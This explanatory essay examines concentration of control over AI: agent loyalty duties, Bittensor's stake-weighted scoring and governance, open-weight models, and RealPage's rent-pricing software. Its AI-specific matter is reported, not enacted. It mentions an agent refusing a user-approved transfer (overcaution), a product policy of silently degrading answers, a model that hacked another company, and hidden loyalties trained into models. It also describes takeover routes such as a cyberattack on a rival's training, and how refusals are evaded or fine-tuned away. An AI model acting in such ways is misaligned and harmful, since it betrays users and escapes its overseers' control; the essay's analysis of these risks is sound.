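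A duty to act for the user resembles a lawyer's duty to a client. It would forbid Meta from suggesting the $300 pram to earn its $15. It would be hard to enforce, because Muse keeps a full record of its actions for the user, but a court would also need to know which shops the agent had passed over and why. The duty also doesn't settle who decides what is good for the user. Anthropic could defend Duet's refusal to move money as loyal because it protects people from expensive errors, while a user who had approved the transfer might call it disobedient. If the law requires agents to serve a user's interests and not just follow instructions, operators will still make many of these judgments, though a court could overrule them.

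Someone who ran an agent on their own machine, using a model whose weights they held, would control its ranking, memory and updates. They would also have to secure it themselves, without a company's monitoring, and a mistake could expose their email and bank details. Most people would probably choose Muse instead. The few who ran their own agents would need access standards most, because Walmart has a reason to sign a deal with Meta but not with each of them.

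## Who governs Bittensor, an open network for AI work

Someone who runs an AI agent at home may need more computing power than one machine has, or a model that no individual could train. Bittensor is a network on which anyone can supply these without a company's permission. Jacob Steeves, a former Google Brain engineer, and Ala Shaabana, a computer scientist, founded it in 2019. The network pays suppliers in its own digital currency, TAO, and keeps its accounts on a blockchain. TAO had a market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026). Maymin works at a business school and co-owns a project on the network.

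### How the network pays for work

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each a small market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Each subnet's owner decides what the work is and how to judge it. Miners, named after Bitcoin's miners, do the work by running AI models instead of racing to add blocks. Validators send the miners tasks and score the answers. A subnet was limited to 256 participants before a 2026 update, which CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* says will raise the limit to 2,500.

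In a subnet for translation, a validator might send the same page to fifty miners and give each a score. About every 72 minutes the blockchain combines the validators' scores and pays out newly created tokens. Miners receive 41 per cent, validators 41 per cent and the subnet's owner 18 per cent. The whole network creates 3,600 TAO a day, which was worth about $1.2 million in March 2026.

Validators could cheat by giving top scores to miners they own. The network therefore weights each validator's scores by its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have deposited. People who own TAO but don't want to judge translations can delegate their tokens to a validator, which passes on part of its earnings after taking a commission.

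For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support, and cuts any higher score to that level. Suppose one validator has 60 per cent of the stake and two others have 20 per cent each. If the large validator gives a miner 0.2 and the others give 0.9, only 40 per cent of the stake supports 0.9, so the miner ends up with 0.2. If the large validator gives 0.9 and the others 0.2, the miner gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A validator with most of the stake can therefore cap any miner's score at the one it gives, and raise a favourite's score considerably. The rule protects miners only while dishonest validators hold less than half of the stake.

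Validators also earn more when their scores match the majority's. This discourages false scores but also honest dissent, and a lazy validator can copy the others' scores.

Stake also determines which subnets get the new TAO. Each subnet has had its own token since February 2025, and a pool in which people exchange it for TAO. Each trade leaves the product of the two amounts in the pool unchanged. If a pool contains 10,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, someone who sells 25,000 more subnet tokens to it receives 2,000 TAO, and the price falls by 36 per cent. Since November 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much more TAO people put into its pool than they take out, with recent weeks counting most. The sale would therefore reduce the subnet's income over the following weeks. The seller needs nobody's permission, and miners can lose money even if they have done nothing wrong.

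### How few wallets could control a subnet

The blockchain is public, so outsiders can measure who has the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) uses daily records from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets (accounts, each controlled by a secret key) in all 64 subnets then active. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI project, so they have an interest in the result, though anyone can check the records.

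They calculated the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if every wallet holds the same amount to 1 if one wallet holds everything. They also calculated the sum of the wallets' squared shares, which gives the effective number of holders.

| Stake within a subnet | Median subnet | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.99 | 0.73 to nearly 1 |
| **Sum of squared shares** | 0.09 | 0.03 to nearly 1 |
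| **Effective number of holders** | 11 | 1 to 30 |
| **Share of the richest 1% of wallets** | 90% | 38% to nearly 100% |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held 51 per cent of the stake. In such a subnet with 1,000 wallets, fewer than ten owners could take control of the scoring by colluding. Older subnets and those with more wallets tended to be less concentrated, but in some subnets with more than 10,000 wallets, under 1 per cent of wallets still held a majority of the stake.

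The Gini coefficient and the share of the richest 1 per cent probably overstate how concentrated control of Bittensor is, because they include miners, who join to work and may have little reason to hold much stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held about two thirds of the stake in the median subnet. The effective number is a fairer measure, because thousands of nearly empty wallets hardly change it.

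Wallet counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people have control. One person can own many wallets, in which case the table overstates the number of controllers. A large validator may depend on thousands of delegators who can move their tokens elsewhere if it misbehaves.

Lui and Sun concluded that Bittensor was paying for wealth more than quality. Among miners, rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with the network's "trust" score, which they used to measure performance. However, the trust score measures how far validators agree about a miner, so a miner could score low despite doing good work if validators fail to recognise it. Testing the miners' answers directly would be more convincing.

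One proposal is for the network to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1 and 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because rich owners could avoid the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets, which they had no reason to do without a cap.

Their data stop the day before the subnets got their own tokens, a change they expected to affect concentration. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since. Maymin's figures, which run to March 2026, cover subnets rather than wallets. New tokens were still very unevenly spread, with the best-paid subnet receiving 77 times as much as the worst-paid.

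### A model trained over the internet

The work itself can be widely distributed. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a technical report published in March, described a language model with 72 billion weights. Covenant AI, one of the main developers of Bittensor subnets, organised the training. More than 70 independent contributors took part, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. They used ordinary internet connections, needed no approval, and could join or leave during the run.

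Developers normally train such a model in one data centre, where thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections over very fast links. Home or office connections are far too slow for this. If each of the 72 billion corrections took two bytes, one exchange would be 144 gigabytes and would take about 38 minutes to send at 500 megabits a second. Covenant's contributors instead each trained their own copy for a while, then sent a heavily compressed summary of the changes. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut the sending time to about 23 seconds.

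Strangers might also send useless or harmful changes to collect the reward, so the run used a system named Gauntlet to check contributions and pay for them. According to the developers' own technical report, the finished model was broadly competitive on standard tests with centrally trained models of similar size. The report doesn't compare it with the strongest models available. Still, the result is good evidence that no single contributor was essential.

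Covenant AI nevertheless set the task, because a subnet's owner writes its rules. The contributors could refuse to take part but couldn't decide what model they were training. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, treats data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance as separate dimensions of decentralisation, and counts a system as decentralised if it satisfies some or all of them. Bittensor could meet that definition through its computing alone, regardless of who controlled its rules.

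### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that "it is decentralization theatre", as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reported. According to Unchained, he accused Steeves of keeping effective control over the Triumvirate, the three-member body that administers the network, and of making changes on his own. He also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets and sold large amounts of TAO to pressure the company.

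Steeves replied on X the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that he denied being able to suspend a subnet's payments.

Steeves's denial could be true even if he caused Covenant's payments to fall. Under the rule in force since November 2025, a large holder can reduce a subnet's income just by selling that subnet's tokens, so the power to suspend payments, which the two men argued about, is only one way to hurt a subnet. Outsiders can see such a sale on the blockchain but may not know who owns the wallet. None of this establishes that Steeves reduced Covenant's payments.

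Covenant AI had some of the same power. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that the company sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, as it left. The entire network takes about ten days to issue that much new TAO. The price fell by 15 per cent according to The Block and more than 20 per cent according to Yellow, so other holders lost money although they had no part in the quarrel.

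### Two keys out of three

Dare's broader claim, that a few people control Bittensor, is easier to check. According to the July 2026 version of Bittensor's *Governance*, changes to the network's code go through "sudo", an administrator's power that requires any two of three Opentensor Foundation keys. Token holders have no vote. The founders led the foundation until February 2026.

According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the three members of the Triumvirate are employees of the foundation, which has not published their names. Only they can pause or upgrade the blockchain. Another organisation, the Rao Foundation, operates the approved computers that add blocks to it. Anyone can become a miner, but only this small group can write the accounts that record what miners earn.

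As few as two people can control Bittensor's rules, however widely stake is distributed. In practice the number may be even smaller, because colleagues who answer to the same employer are hardly independent.

It is harder to say whether Steeves directs them. He stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive two months before Covenant AI left, and now works as a core developer at the Rao Foundation. The Opentensor Foundation has not disclosed who runs it. The documents strongly support Dare's claim that control is concentrated, but they neither confirm nor refute his claim that Steeves holds it.

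Two employees with keys can change Bittensor's code, which contradicts some of the Opentensor Foundation's own publicity. The foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* says that openness and decentralisation are "immutably written into its code".

### What has changed since

Token holders used to have more say, at least on paper. In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* required a Senate of leading validators to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by a majority. An older guide from Taostats, a data service for the network, gives the Senate twelve seats. To vote, a validator needed more than 2 per cent of all stake, counting tokens that others had delegated to it. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software, and its replacement is not ready.

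| | Who can propose a change | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2024** | The Triumvirate | Half of the Senate, or the Triumvirate |
| **Mid-2026** | The Triumvirate | Two of its three members |
| **Planned** | Up to 20 appointed proposers | Two Triumvirate members, or a majority of up to 32 reviewers |

TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported that the developers had begun to redesign the system by February 2026, before the dispute. In May, Steeves promised the new voting system for the summer. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, still warned that the new system was not in operation. Steeves is aiming for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

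Under the plan, the Triumvirate has seven days to vote on a proposal, and two votes in favour send it to the reviewers. Half of the reviewers' seats go to the validators with the most stake and half to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The reviewers have between one and two days to object, and the change takes effect unless at least 51 per cent vote against it. If this means 51 per cent of all 32 reviewers, opponents need 17 votes, and not voting has the same effect as supporting the proposal.

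The reviewers would be able to block changes but not propose them. Every important decision, including a change to the Triumvirate's membership, would first have to pass the Triumvirate, so nobody could replace its members without the consent of two of them. Until the reviewers' seats are filled, the Triumvirate would have no outside check.

Steeves's May roadmap also included a way to take over a subnet from its owner, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The subnet would have to be more than a year old, and challengers would need 10 per cent of its "conviction", a score that builds up over time. This would let others act against an owner who behaved badly, but it would also make owners less secure. The developers need the sudo keys to switch it on.

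### Why token votes concentrate

Giving every token a vote may still leave control with a few large holders. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 organisations that let token holders vote on how to run programs on the Ethereum blockchain, most of them financial services. The sample was limited to active organisations with large treasuries and did not include Bittensor. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

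This is partly because people start with unequal numbers of tokens, but the voting rules make the inequality worse. Many organisations ask holders to register before they can vote, which helps to keep out tokens in the organisation's own treasury. In the 36 organisations that required it, holders had registered an average of only 21 per cent of eligible tokens. At that level, a group with just over 10.5 per cent of eligible tokens has a majority even if everyone who registered votes.

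Exchanges hold many of the other tokens in their own wallets for customers who trade them. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap, one of the organisations, using customers' tokens. It withdrew after public outcry and said it had made a mistake. Letting exchanges vote with these tokens gives a few companies enormous influence, but customers lose their votes if exchanges don't.

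Some organisations also require voters to stake their tokens, which locks them up for a time. Otherwise an attacker can buy a large number of tokens, vote to empty the treasury and sell them again. None of the organisations that required staking had suffered such an attack. But a holder who wants the most votes and income may have to lock tokens up for as long as four years. Many instead give them to an intermediary, which locks them up and issues a substitute that the holder can sell at any time. The holder gets most of the income and the intermediary gets the votes. One such intermediary, Convex, has 53 per cent of the votes in Curve, an exchange for digital currencies. Another, Aura, has 65 per cent in Balancer, a similar service, so the minimum controlling coalition in both organisations is one.

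Delegation has a smaller effect. It lets busy holders pass their votes to someone who follows the issues, but most organisations let them choose only one delegate, so votes accumulate with well-known delegates. In Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates had 19.5 percentage points more of the vote than the ten largest direct voters. In about 40 per cent of the organisations with delegation, it made almost no difference.

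Pahari and colleagues recommend letting a wallet divide its votes among several people. An exchange or intermediary could then give each customer the votes that go with their tokens, much as stockbrokers can do for shareholders. This would reduce the power of intermediaries, but people with many tokens would still have many votes.

Bittensor's plan avoids part of the problem by giving each reviewer one vote, regardless of stake. Validator seats depend on average stake over time, so nobody could gain one by borrowing tokens for a day. But the software identifies reviewers by their keys, so one person with several large wallets could hold several seats.

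### The case for a slow handover

Bittensor's developers have been open about being in charge. A roadmap from Bittensor calls the project "operationally centralized" and says the foundation kept careful control to protect the network and ensure it worked. The roadmap calls for handing over block production, administration and governance together, because outsiders who controlled only one could break the other two.

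This argument is serious because two people with keys can repair a flaw in the code before a thief exploits it, while a public vote would take days and might reveal the flaw to the thief. Lui and Sun's figures also suggest that an early handover to stake-weighted voting could have moved control from a known foundation to a few anonymous wallets, if stake across the network was as concentrated as it was within most subnets.

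The people who would lose power in the handover also decide when it is complete. The Triumvirate could have kept the Senate until its replacement was ready. According to The Block, the system that would let validators and subnet owners vote was originally due in the first half of 2026. It was still not in operation in early August. Software projects often run late, so the delay is not evidence of bad faith, but holders have no way to enforce the new date.

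### What Covenant AI could take with it

Steeves's defenders could also point out that Covenant AI left, which a company under someone's complete control couldn't have done. Covenant AI kept its staff and training methods, and anyone who has a finished model's weights can keep using it without the network. Bittensor's code is open source, so dissatisfied members could copy it and start a rival. Bitcoin and Ethereum both split this way after disputes their communities couldn't resolve.

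How easily participants can leave depends on their role. A miner can rent the same chips to someone else. A delegator can move tokens to another validator, but must sell them to leave the Triumvirate's control. A subnet's owner loses the income that pays the miners, and a copy of the network would be unable to pay anyone until people believed its new currency was worth something. Holders of a subnet's tokens are in the worst position, because they have to sell them into a pool where every sale lowers the price.

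The departure put some pressure on the network's leaders, since a fall in TAO's price hurts anyone who holds a lot of it. The redesign had already begun, so the departure can't have caused it, though it may have made it more urgent. If a rival network could pay miners as well as Bittensor does, the Triumvirate would have to govern in a way that kept developers from leaving. Without one, a developer who depends on the network's payments has little choice but to accept what two of the three key holders decide.

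## Open-weight models held by many

A developer that disagrees with a network such as Bittensor can leave and keep its model, because the weights are a file that works on any suitable machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral AI put the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Every organisation that downloads them has the same model, but each decides what its own copy does.

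### What a holder can do that a customer cannot

Suppose the restaurant supply wholesaler installs an open-weight model on a server in its own office. Its complaints agent no longer needs a supplier's key, and no supplier can read its requests, slow them down or refuse them. The model runs without an internet connection, though the agent still needs one to receive email.

The wholesaler can also train the model further, which developers call fine-tuning. Training a new model from scratch would cost far too much. The wholesaler would collect several thousand old complaints whose decisions it was happy with, and a training program would adjust the weights until the model's answers came closer to those decisions. Some suppliers of hosted models also offer fine-tuning, but they keep the resulting weights and decide what customers may train the model to do.

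People who hold a model's weights can keep using it after its developer withdraws it. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024), retired it on 30 March 2025. Customers of the hosted version had to move to another model, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running Large 2. The weights are still on the company's page.

Holding a copy of a model also protects users from changes they can't see, because the developer can't alter a model on someone else's server. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a rival AI system, then reversed it after researchers criticised it.

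A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it was trained. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found the weights of Mistral Large 3 but no training code or information about its training data. A holder can therefore adjust that model but can't rebuild it. If someone at a developer had trained a hidden loyalty into an open model, every copy would have that loyalty, and holders would lack the training records that might help them find it.

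### Eight accelerators for one model

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, and they work best when the whole model fits in their memory. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding them would take at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

Six would leave only about 100 gigabytes of working memory to keep track of the text the model has read for each request, while eight would leave nearly 500. All of Mistral's own examples use eight, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a report by the Austrian site news.at. The model includes 128 specialised sub-networks and uses only four of them at a time, along with one shared sub-network. This makes it faster, but all of them must stay in memory because the next word may need a different four.

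Holders can compress the weights to half a byte each, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. This would shrink Large 4 to 525 gigabytes and reduce the minimum number of accelerators to three. Mistral has published a compressed version for Nvidia's newest chips. Even so, open models are getting harder to run. Mistral's largest open model has grown more than eightfold in a little over two years, from the 123 billion parameters of Large 2.

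Suppose a server with eight accelerators costs £300,000 and lasts four years. Buying one to answer complaints would cost the wholesaler £75,000 a year, before electricity and staff. Renting the same server at £20 an hour for 2,000 office hours a year would cost £40,000. At prices like these, the wholesaler would rent, because buying becomes cheaper only above 3,750 hours a year, or about ten hours every day. A bank, a large hospital group or a government department might use a server that much.

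If the wholesaler rents servers, a cloud host can again stop the agent. But the wholesaler is better placed than with a hosted model, because it can copy the same weights to another host and get the same behaviour. It would avoid most of the cost of leaving a model supplier.

Individuals can run smaller models. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year.

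### Licences, new versions and the download site

Mistral's licence lets holders train Large 4 further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence to offer the model to others as a service. The wholesaler can therefore run the model itself on a rented server, but a hosting firm can't sell the wholesaler ready-made access unless Mistral agrees.

Large 2 came with stricter terms. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*, at the model's release, that the licence covered only research and non-commercial use, and that businesses could pay for Mistral's hosted version. Once Mistral retired the hosted version, a business that wanted to keep using Large 2 needed a commercial licence, even if it already had the weights.

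A developer cannot use a licence to shut down copies of its model. Mistral can sue a business that breaks the terms, but the model keeps running in the meantime. The threat of a lawsuit is enough to deter a wholesaler with a known address and assets to lose, but it would do little against an anonymous holder, or one in a country whose courts ignore Mistral's claims.

Holders depend more on developers for new versions. Konwinski put the full cost of training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in the billions of dollars. If 5,000 organisations of equal size run Large 4, the effective number of controllers is 5,000 for the running copies and one for its successor. Developers also change their minds about open releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models, which means it had stopped. Holders could switch to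 another developer's open model and keep using their old one in the meantime.

Most people looking for an open-weight model would look on Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September to buy for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

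Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still gain an advantage. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (Indian Express, 2026) reported concern that models on the site could come to run fastest on Nvidia's hardware, and suggested that rival chipmakers might be less willing to rely on the site. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*).

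The site's owner has little power over anyone who has already saved a model. At one gigabit a second, Large 4 takes about two hours and twenty minutes to copy, and any holder could put it on another site if the licence allowed. The owner has more power over people who have not yet chosen a model, because it decides what they see first and which chips the simplest instructions are written for. Nvidia already dominates the chip market, so a holder who distrusted it would need both another site and another maker's chips.

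### Four months behind

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

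These figures are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi and scored 159.4. Epoch gives a range of about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These ranges overlap, so a change in the average lag from three months to four could be noise.

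Open models are further behind on other tests. In October 2026 Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. It cautions that some private testers may have used outside hosts that ran the open models badly.

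A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

The leading open models come from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all released strong ones. Among American open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Mistral claims that its Large 4 has the highest Artificial Analysis score of any Western open model, but acknowledges that Chinese models are ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A European firm that wants its own copy of the strongest open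 model would therefore probably download a Chinese one. Beijing could not take that copy back, though it could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing new models.

### Whether the holder of an older model is an independent power

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can refuse the developer's requests, and the developer can't stop them. It is less clear whether they can also hold out against someone with a newer model, which matters little to the wholesaler but a great deal to a government. Chatham House, a foreign affairs think tank, expects countries to seek AI that they control, even if it is less advanced. It suggests that if investors lose interest in funding frontier models, attention could shift to cheaper open models and to putting "good enough" AI to use. Smaller countries would be better placed to compete on those terms, but they would still be months behind in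 a cyber conflict.

How much those months matter depends on how fast AI improves. Beren Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that one system could pull too far ahead for anyone to resist only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over the nearest rival.

Suppose a leader and a follower improve at the same rate and the follower is four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26 times, as capable as the follower. If it doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, sixteen times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the advantage from a four-month lead grows as progress speeds up.

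Millidge thought the slower cases were more likely, though he called his discussion highly speculative. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a leader four months ahead can train about one before its rival catches up. Returns to extra computing power seem to diminish, and new chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive. He allowed that a system that learned continuously, without retraining, might improve much faster.

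The leader would also have to turn its advantage into power before the others caught up. Winning elections or cornering the market for computing would probably take too long. Millidge considered a cyberattack on a rival's training the quickest method. He thought defence generally has the advantage in cyberspace, but suspected that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

His other argument is that weaker actors form coalitions against anyone who gets too strong, as states have often done. Suppose a leader has 40 per cent of the world's computing power and four rivals have 15 per cent each. Together the rivals have 60 per cent and can outmatch the leader. But if one of them changes sides, the leader has 55 per cent, and it can offer that rival a better deal than the coalition can. Coalitions are most reliable when every member expects to be the leader's next target.

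The opposing view, which Millidge described as the usual one in writing about advanced AI, is that a small lead compounds because the leader can use its best model to speed up its own research. If the leader doubles its capability every three months and the follower every four, then after two years the leader has doubled eight times and the follower six, so the ratio between their capabilities has quadrupled. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads a quarter of the company's research makes this mechanism plausible.

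Epoch's figures show no runaway lead so far, but they leave out models that only a developer's own staff can use, so the true lead could be longer. But a secret lead may be hard to keep. Rodriguez reported that, according to Kokotajlo, security experts at the main AI companies had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted.

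Millidge's argument applies more to developers than to holders of the weights. A hospital that downloads Large 4 can't respond to a leader's next model by building its own. It can keep up only if some developer near the frontier continues to publish weights. Five rival developers could keep one another in check for decades without releasing any more weights.

### Zuckerberg, Masnick and Konwinski

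Mark Zuckerberg argued for wide distribution in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He wrote that no single superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. He thought safety would come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expected justice to be fairer than it is now. The writer Ramez Naam similarly argued in *Two AI futures to choose from* that a world in which almost everyone has powerful AI is more secure than one that relies on a single well-built system.

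Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Much of what Zuckerberg promised was a free personal agent like Muse, a hosted service that Meta runs itself. Control would spread only through the weights he promised to publish, for a new model called Muse Glimmer and a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

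Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, replied two days later in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*. He agreed that open weights matter and that concentrated power is dangerous, but thought Zuckerberg was the last person to trust with the cause. He blamed Zuckerberg more than anyone else for turning an open web into closed platforms, and recalled that Facebook had sued a company that built a service on top of it. Meta had also promised to connect Threads, its short-message network, to an open standard that lets rival networks exchange posts, but put that work into "maintenance mode" once Threads had grown. Masnick expected Meta to treat open models the same way once it no longer trailed in AI. He also thought that giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer would produce an unprecedented legal arms race.

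As he said, his criticism of Zuckerberg's motives doesn't weaken the case for open weights, but it is relevant to how long the supply will last. A company that publishes models because it is behind has less reason to do so once it leads. The same caution applies to the companies that signed a July letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Mistral among the signatories, along with Nvidia, which sells the chips that holders need to run the models.

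Konwinski wanted a supplier with different motives, so he proposed a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, strong models and staff. Public and charitable money would support it, along with help from companies. He thought publishing weights was not enough, because the best scientists would still have to join a closed laboratory to work at the frontier. He conceded that a commons would never match the largest companies' budgets, but hoped that having less money would lead its scientists to methods those companies had overlooked.

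His model was the early internet, which stayed open because a few people designed shared rules that nobody owned. Those rules survived, but Masnick complains that Meta built its closed platforms on top of them, and a commons for AI might not prevent that either. A commons could give holders a steadier source of new models, but people without a server would still rent, and might still choose Meta's free agent.

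### Misuse and the defenders' head start

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that hosts its models can add a filter, as Anthropic did in June, or close the account of a customer who plans an attack, but a developer can do neither once it has published a model. The July letter acknowledged this loss of control and asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions.

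Safeguards inside the model help less than they seem to. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests. If each attempt had an independent 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty different requests would get at least one through about half the time. A skilled attacker could also fine-tune the refusals away. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

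Developers of the Firefox browser sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Zuckerberg replied that defenders would have the same models, more computing power to run them and, in some cases, more advanced models. He pointed out that Hugging Face had used open models to repair its systems after the attack in July. In his view, restricting what people can use would leave small organisations unprotected and concentrate power. He proposed instead that developers give governments access to new models before training ends.

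This is a good answer when defenders can act as fast as attackers. In the Firefox case they could not, because users had not yet received the existing fix. A strong model helps those users only if Firefox's developers also use it to shorten that delay. The answer is weaker for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. But that may be partly because few people had the skill, which a capable model could supply.

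Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some protection. Closed models reached GLM-5.3's level in cyber tasks six or seven months before it did, so defenders with access to them could look for the same flaws first. But that access depends on the developer and its government, as America's allies found when the US order took Mythos 5 offline.

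## Separate owners whose agents behave alike

Organisations that hold the same open-weight model can't give one another orders, but their copies may still make the same decisions. If every restaurant supply wholesaler in a city let the same model set its prices, restaurants could choose among many sellers but find little difference in what they charge. A version of this problem arose when American landlords used older software.

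### Landlords who shared a pricing program

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, the software collected confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. One model estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and two others estimated how likely current tenants were to renew. The software used these estimates, among other inputs, to recommend a rent.

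Suppose two blocks of flats on the same street each have five flats empty at $1,600 a month. If neither owner knows how the other is doing, each has a reason to cut the rent to $1,500 to fill its flats first. A program with both owners' records can detect that tenants in both blocks are renewing at $1,600, and can advise both owners to keep the rent there. Renters are then never offered $1,500, although the owners have not spoken to each other.

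The department alleged that the program also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. It said that landlords discussed pricing strategy at user meetings, and that they and RealPage knew the software was designed to align their prices. The government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025.

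RealPage settled that November, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. With narrow exceptions, the company may no longer use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and landlords who want the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the limits individually. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that the settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. One critic, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025), called the settlement a green light for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy.

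Renters brought their own class action against dozens of landlords. In October 2026 a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Neither settlement required a court to decide how much the software had raised rents, and the amount landlords will pay to end a lawsuit is a poor measure of that increase.

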